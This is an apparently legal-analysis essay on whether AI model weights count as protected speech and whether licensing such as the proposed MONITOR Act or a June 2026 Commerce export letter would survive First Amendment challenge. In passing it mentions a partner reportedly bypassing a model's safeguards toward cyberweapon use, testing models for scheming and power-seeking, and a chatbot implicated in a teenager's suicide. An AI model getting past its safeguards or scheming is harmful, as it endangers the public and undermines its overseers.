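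Model weights are a product of protected speech, but that does not automatically make them speech. Readers of a published anthology can see what the editor selected, whereas publishing weights does not reveal the training texts the developer selected, which the developer often keeps secret.

The line between data and instructions is also hard to maintain. The program that runs a language model is short and much the same from one model to the next. Almost all of the difference between a model that can write working attack code and one that produces nonsense comes from the weights. If the government could regulate only the algorithms, it would be regulating code that everyone already has.

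The claim is also limited to language models. Paradis assumes that models of protein folding or the game of Go have only the protection that scientific data generally have. Under his theory, a government could face a stricter test for restricting a chatbot than for restricting a model that designs proteins.

### Editorial choices and the right to receive information

Commentators on AI and speech cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) more often than any other Supreme Court case. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank users' posts. The majority explained that choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself expressive, even when a platform uses algorithms to do it. The Court gave this explanation as guidance to the lower courts and sent the cases back because those courts had not properly examined the laws' full range of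 applications.

In *AI + 1A*, published by the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) extends *Moody* to AI companies because they choose training data, set the goals of training and decide what a model should refuse. He cites Google's Gemini, which produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. The public blamed Google, and the company changed the system. Barthold takes this as proof that people regard a model's output as the result of its developer's choices.

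Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a doubt about this reasoning in a separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Barthold answers that the First Amendment has never required a set amount of human choice. In *Hurley*, the organizers of a Boston parade had the right to exclude a group even though they had let almost everyone else march. A library is protected too, although no librarian knows every opinion in its books.

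Some supporters of regulation accept part of this argument. At a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, but rejected the idea that everything about AI is speech.

Barthold writes about outputs, and his argument is weaker when applied to weights. Social media users see a platform's choices when they open their feeds, but people who download weights see none of the developer's choices until they run the model, and can then undo many of them by fine-tuning. Developers also do much of their training to make models more capable, and a decision to make a model better at chemistry is not an editorial opinion in the ordinary sense.

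His other argument rests on the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Dobson Santiago points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026) that the addressees could sue even though the senders were foreign governments with doubtful rights of their own. An American who wanted to download Chinese weights could use the same reasoning. But Corliss Lamont wanted a magazine he could read, whereas a file of weights is useful only when a computer runs it, so a court would still have to decide whether the file is information or a machine part.

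### Weights as a tool for speaking

People use language models to write, translate, draw and argue. A law that keeps the weights from them can therefore limit their speech even if the weights themselves are not speech. The main opponents of protection partly accept this. Rozenshtein writes that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though he thinks the game's object code is unprotected. Salib and colleagues agree that tools for expression receive some protection, though less than speech itself, and that a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government would be void.

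A challenger could argue from older law that a license for a tool can restrain speech just as a license for a text does. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. England's Licensing Act of 1662, part of the history behind the American hostility to prior restraints, required approval of books and also limited the number of master printers and presses. The government would answer that a printing press does little except print, while an advanced model can also design proteins or break into computers.

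Rozenshtein limits his concession by noting that most people use AI through hosted services and do not need the weights. This point holds for a law that restricts only open release, but it is weaker for the MONITOR Act, whose approval requirement is not limited to open release. If the government refused approval, the public could not use the model through a hosted service or by running the weights themselves. Hosting is also an imperfect substitute for the weights, because the company can see what its users write and can refuse their requests.

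A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny if a challenger relied on the tool argument. Rozenshtein expects the same test when someone posts weights to protest AI regulation. In that rare case, posting the weights conveys a message even if nobody can read the file.

### What courts have said about outputs

Courts have begun to consider whether AI-generated text is speech, mostly in lawsuits over harm. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

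The best-known ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of intimate exchanges with the chatbot. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. She relied partly on Barrett's opinion in *Moody*. But she ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech.

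Conway left open whether chatbot output is speech, though commentators often report that she ruled it is not. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. EFF and CDT filed a brief arguing that outputs can reflect the expressive choices of both developers and users. The case settled in January 2026, as Dobson Santiago reports, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

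A Georgia state court took a different approach the same month in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host as an embezzler, and he sued for defamation. The judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, including the First Amendment rules that protect publishers, without deciding whether the output was speech.

In a newer dispute, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a Minnesota law that bars developers from letting users create fake nude images of identifiable people. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, and xAI calls it a content-based restriction on speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On October 2 the Eighth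 Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is unclear whether the judges thought AI images were speech.

OpenAI has also raised a First Amendment defense in a federal lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she disputes the defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

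A ruling that outputs are speech would not settle the status of weights. A court could protect everything a chatbot writes and still treat the weights as equipment, like a printing press, giving them only the weaker protection due to a tool. It could also protect the publication of weights but not outputs. Even if outputs were unprotected because no human chose the words, a researcher who published weights to support a scientific claim would still be communicating with other researchers.

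Protecting a model's outputs as speech would mainly affect which reasons a government could give for refusing a license. Refusing one because a model praises terrorism would penalize the views in its outputs, while refusing one because it can hack power stations would concern what it does. A refusal based on instructions for making a weapon would fall between the two, since the words themselves are dangerous.

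## If weights are protected, would a license requirement be struck down?

A license requirement could survive even if model weights count as speech. The Supreme Court has almost never let the government suppress a particular publication, but it has accepted some licensing systems with strict procedures, and it holds permits that have nothing to do with what anyone says to a lower standard. Which of these rules would apply to a license for AI models is unsettled. Thorlin (2026) thinks the Court's rulings leave the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*.

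### Orders against a particular publication

The rule hardest for the government to satisfy comes from *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden, and the justices gave their reasons in separate opinions.

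Justice Potter Stewart could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lawyers now quote this phrase as the Court's test, though only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion. Justice William Brennan wanted stricter proof, that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something comparable to endangering a troop ship at sea. He dismissed claims that it "could" or "might" do harm.

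A government that refused to let a developer publish weights would struggle to meet either standard. A model that can help design a pathogen harms nobody until someone uses it for that purpose, which may happen months after release or never.

White's opinion helps the government somewhat. He stressed that Congress had passed no law authorizing such injunctions, and a licensing statute would supply that authorization. But Stewart wrote that the courts would have to decide whether such a law was constitutional, and the government would still have to prove the harm.

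Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, accepted such proof in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In March 1979, Warren blocked it with a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. This time the government had a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone creates it. Warren accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Officials worried about AI similarly argue that a model could speed up a weapons program.

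The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information, so no appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning. The article ran in November 1979 (First Amendment Encyclopedia). Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

### Licensing systems and permits

A licensing law applies to everyone who wants to publish, so courts examine its procedures closely. The main requirements come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but still convicted him for not submitting it.

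The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set three conditions for film censorship. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected. Within a short fixed period, the censor must either issue a license or go to court to stop the showing. The law must also ensure a prompt final decision by a judge.

Brennan, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that a censor is likely to be less sensitive to free speech than a court is, and that slow or costly court review makes the censor's decision final in practice. In the only reported Maryland case that showed how long an appeal took, the first court ruling came after four months and the final one after six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case.

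*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerns the standards officials must follow when granting or refusing a license. An Ohio city let its mayor decide who could put newspaper vending boxes on public property, with almost no limit on the reasons for refusing. The Court held that a newspaper could challenge the law without first applying for a permit, because officials with unbridled discretion can punish critics and hide the motive. It restricted such challenges to laws closely connected to expression, and gave building permits as an example of a license that poses little danger of censorship. A developer and the government would therefore dispute whether a license to release weights is more like a permit for newspaper boxes or a building permit.

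The government's best precedent is *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana objected that the ordinance lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. A unanimous Court held that the ordinance did not need those safeguards, because the permit requirement applied equally to picnickers, soccer players and protesters, and none of the 13 grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say.

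Chicago still needed adequate standards and effective court review. The Court found the city's grounds for refusing an event reasonably specific, including one that covered events that would create "an unreasonable danger to the health or safety" of park users or others. An AI statute could borrow that language. Judges might find it too vague for AI, though, because officials have long experience judging the dangers of crowds and much less experience with models.

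*Thomas* also weakens one argument from the withdrawn appeals opinion in *Bernstein*, that the government's purpose is irrelevant to whether a license is a prior restraint. In *Thomas*, three years later, the Supreme Court relaxed the rules for a permit largely because its purpose had nothing to do with content. But *Thomas* concerned public parks, where two groups cannot use the same lawn at the same time. Publishing weights does not take space from anyone, and a developer refused a license cannot simply publish on another day.

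### Does a capability test judge function or content?

The choice between these precedents depends largely on what the regulator examines. Mark and Scher agree with Salib and colleagues about the function of testing. They think tests for power-seeking, scheming and dangerous skills aim to contain conduct. They contrast such tests with the censorship of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests.

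The D.C. Circuit, which hears many lawsuits against federal agencies, reasoned similarly in *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), a case about the copyright law used against DeCSS. As Mark and Scher report, the court accepted that the law might incidentally make some things harder to express in code, but found that the law did not target expression.

Opponents can reply that regulators test language models mostly by reading model output. Mark and Scher concede that a court might well find such tests content-based. They also acknowledge that safety training can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, so a test aimed at weapons might indirectly alter the model's answers about politics.

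The answer may depend on which test the license is based on. In a hacking test, evaluators connect a model to a simulated company network and record whether it breaks in. In a biology test, they ask it how to make a pathogen more contagious and grade the answers. A pathogen might do more harm, but a license based on hacking tests is easier to defend as content-neutral because the biology test grades words.

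*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) supports this distinction. A federal law banned "material support" for terrorist groups, and a human rights organization wanted to teach two such groups peaceful ways to resolve disputes. The Supreme Court treated the ban as content-based in that situation because the teaching's legality depended on whether it conveyed a specific skill. A biology test also measures whether a model can convey a specific skill.

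The Court nevertheless upheld the ban without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that the government could defend a content-based AI license by pointing to future harms, and that a court would find the risk of biological weapons more persuasive than the more abstract risk of humans losing control of AI.

*Holder* is weaker support than they suggest. The justices stressed that the law left people free to speak independently about terrorist groups and covered only support given to those groups or coordinated with them. A developer who posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with a terrorist group. The law also punished people after they acted, rather than requiring them to get permission first.

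If a court found a license content-neutral, *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) would help the government. Congress had effectively banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech but treated it as content-neutral, because keeping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users was a sufficient reason unrelated to content. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny, deferred to the government's predictions about national security, and upheld the law.

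Justice Brennan had refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers on the basis of predictions. A developer would emphasize that difference and point out that the Court called its *TikTok* ruling narrow. The law in that case targeted a foreign adversary's control of one app, whereas an AI license would restrict American companies regardless of their foreign ties.

### What a defensible license would need

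In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme can survive if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a government burden to justify each refusal. They also say a content-neutral scheme would not need these procedural safeguards, which goes too far because *Thomas* still requires standards and court review. The paper's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, describes the analysis as a starting point and mainly Mark's work.

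*Freedman* requires the government to prove that refusing a license is justified, but most safety licensing puts the burden of proof on the applicant. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe, and Mark and Scher want AI developers to show the same about their models before release. Congress could reconcile the two approaches by requiring developers to hand over models and test results while leaving the Commerce Department to prove the danger. *Freedman* allowed states to require that every film be submitted in advance.

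The government might face a lighter burden under a later case, *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses. Three justices would have required prompt decisions and review but left it to the applicant to sue. They reasoned that a business that needs a license to survive has a strong incentive to fight for it. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model has the same incentive, but a university laboratory that gives its weights away might give up, as Brennan feared small theaters would.

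*Freedman* lets censors screen out obscene films because obscenity has no First Amendment protection. In the Pentagon Papers case, Brennan wrote that *Freedman* did not apply because the newspapers' material was protected. If all weights are protected speech, good procedure alone would not justify withholding any of them. The government would also have to show that its license requirement was content-neutral or could pass strict scrutiny, or that the most dangerous weights fall outside protection.

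Building in the procedural protections anyway, as Vagle recommends, would limit the damage if Congress guessed wrong about whether weights are speech. Without them, a court that ruled weights were speech could strike down the whole license requirement. If a court instead ruled that weights were not speech, the protections would mainly have caused the regulator some delay and expense.

### The Commerce Department's letter of June 12

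The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic shows how a license can work without these protections, though the order concerned access to hosted models, not the publication of weights.

On Friday, June 12, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company confidentially and immediately.

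Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but applied the order to all foreign nationals. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. But Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the order a "standardless export letter" and urged Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process.

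He also noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order while his department was in a legal fight with Anthropic. The *Lakewood* rule exists to prevent this kind of suspicion, because without published standards, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials acted on a security risk or a grudge.

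On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and they lost access to the Anthropic models that Legion's product depends on. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction. Anthropic did not join the suit.

Legion argued that using a hosted model is not an export and that AI models are "informational materials", a category that Congress exempted from some economic sanctions. These arguments concern the limits of the department's statutory authority and are separate from the prior restraint objection. The models were still offline on June 24, when The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) appeared. By November, Anthropic was offering the public a later version,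 Claude Fable 5.2.

Commerce could try to use the same kind of letter against a developer about to publish weights. Rozenshtein thinks export law fits weights better than it fits hosted access, because the weights are the technology itself.

### The same checklist for the MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act would replace this sort of improvisation with a public law covering every developer of an advanced model. Whether its approval requirement could survive a legal challenge depends on the details of the bill, which Congress can still amend.

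| Safeguard | Commerce letter of June 12 | What a court would look for in the MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Commerce did not say what Anthropic had to fix | Named capabilities and test thresholds, instead of a general power to refuse unsafe models |
| Deadline | The order took effect at once | A short fixed period for a decision, and a rule for what happens if officials miss it |
| Burden | Anthropic had to seek a license | Commerce must prove the danger after the developer submits its model |
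| Court review | The 2018 export control law excludes the usual court review of agency decisions, though judges can generally still hear constitutional claims | A prompt ruling by a judge who can see the evidence |
| Publicity | Confidential until Bloomberg published the letter on June 16 | Public rules and written reasons, with secrecy only for dangerous details |

The deadline may be easier to meet than it looks. In *Freedman*, Brennan observed that theaters schedule films well in advance and suggested that exhibitors could submit them early enough for a court to rule before opening night. Developers also plan their releases, so they could submit a nearly finished model. The regulator would still need time to test the final version, because late training can change what a model can do.

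The bill also relies on independent verification organizations to test models. If a developer needs a favorable report from one before Commerce will consider its application, a slow tester could block publication without any official refusing a license. To satisfy *Freedman*, the deadline would have to cover testing as well as the official decision, and the developer would need a way to challenge an unfavorable report.

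Secrecy in licensing decisions is harder to limit. Officials might refuse a license because a model found a flaw in power-grid software, and explaining the refusal in public could help attackers. A judge could examine the evidence privately, but *Freedman* requires an adversary proceeding, in which both sides are heard, so the developer's lawyers would also need access to the evidence to answer it.

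### Does it matter that weights cannot be recalled?

The government's best reason for acting before publication is that nobody can recall published weights, so fines or lawsuits afterward may not be an adequate substitute for a license. This matters if a court asks whether the government had a less restrictive option.

Opponents answer that comparable weights are already public, mostly from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. In October, the research group Epoch AI put that gap at six to seven months.

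In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that across a broader set of abilities, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

By Raschka's figures, the best American open weights are about three months behind Chinese weights that anyone can already download, so refusing a license for a model like Ergo would keep few capabilities out of circulation. The government would have a much stronger case for refusing a license to publish the weights of a leading closed model. That refusal would delay public access to the new capabilities by roughly three months, or six to seven months for hacking capabilities, if Chinese developers kept pace.

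In the Pentagon Papers case, several justices gave weight to the earlier disclosure of the study. White doubted that an injunction could prevent much of the harm because publication had already begun, and Justice William O. Douglas noted that many copies already existed. The government dropped the *Progressive* case after others printed the information. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that its rule would materially help.

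The government could reply that a few months are valuable because software companies could use them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a more capable model. Two models with similar average scores can also differ greatly in one dangerous skill. In *TikTok*, the Court repeated that the government need not address every part of a problem at once.

A license could also make the United States more dependent on foreign models. Hedlin wants the country to make safer open-weight models a national priority, and warns that it will otherwise cede the global ecosystem to China. If a slow licensing process discouraged American developers from publishing, users would still have Chinese weights, with whatever safeguards the Chinese developers chose to include.

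Congress could answer much of this objection by exempting any model that is no more dangerous than weights already publicly available. Export rules have a similar exception for widely distributed software, which the Harvard Law Review essay links to First Amendment values. The regulator would have to compare models on specific dangerous skills, not just overall scores, and repeat the comparison every few months as new weights appeared.
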